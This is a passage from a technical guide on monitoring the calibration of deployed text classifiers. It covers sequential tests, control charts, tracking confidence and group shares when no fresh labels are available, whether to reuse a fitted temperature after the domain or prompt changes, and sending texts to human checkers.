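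A fixed number of tests doesn't suit a system that runs indefinitely. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, points out that an ordinary test, repeated for long enough, will eventually raise a false alarm about a stable model. His alternative limits the false alarm rate however long it runs, but takes much longer to detect a change that affects only some inputs. The control chart in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) accumulates evidence from each new batch, and the user chooses beforehand how large a shift or stretch of the log odds to detect. A planned quarterly test is simpler for a team that labels 100 texts a month. With 300 labels and 80% accuracy, it can detect gaps of about 6.5 points.

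If the test finds a gap, the team can fit the new correction on the same labels, but needs others to check it.

### What to do without fresh labels

Without labels, a team can still track mean confidence, the frequency of each predicted label and the share of texts from each known group. A sudden change in any of these is a reason to investigate, but calibration can worsen while all of them stay stable. In the complaints example, mean confidence stays at 80% however much the mix changes, so the team can detect the problem only by tracking the share of billing complaints.

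Whether to keep the old temperature depends on what has changed. When only the domain or language was new, and the task and prompt stayed the same, the old temperature lowered average ECE in every test by Dan and Roth and by Ahuja and colleagues, though often not by enough. Jin and colleagues applied a temperature fitted on general instructions to multiple-choice questions, and it raised ECE for two of four models. LLaMA-7B's results on SST-2 are evidence against keeping a temperature after the prompt changes. A team that has changed the prompt and can't refit should go back to the old prompt, or use the new one without treating the model's confidence as a probability.

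The methods described earlier that estimate a temperature from unlabelled texts are another option, but their results also need to be checked against labelled texts. Until that is possible, the safest course is to use confidence only to decide which texts people check first, and to have them check more texts than before. If they also check a random sample of the confident answers, their decisions will provide the missing labels.
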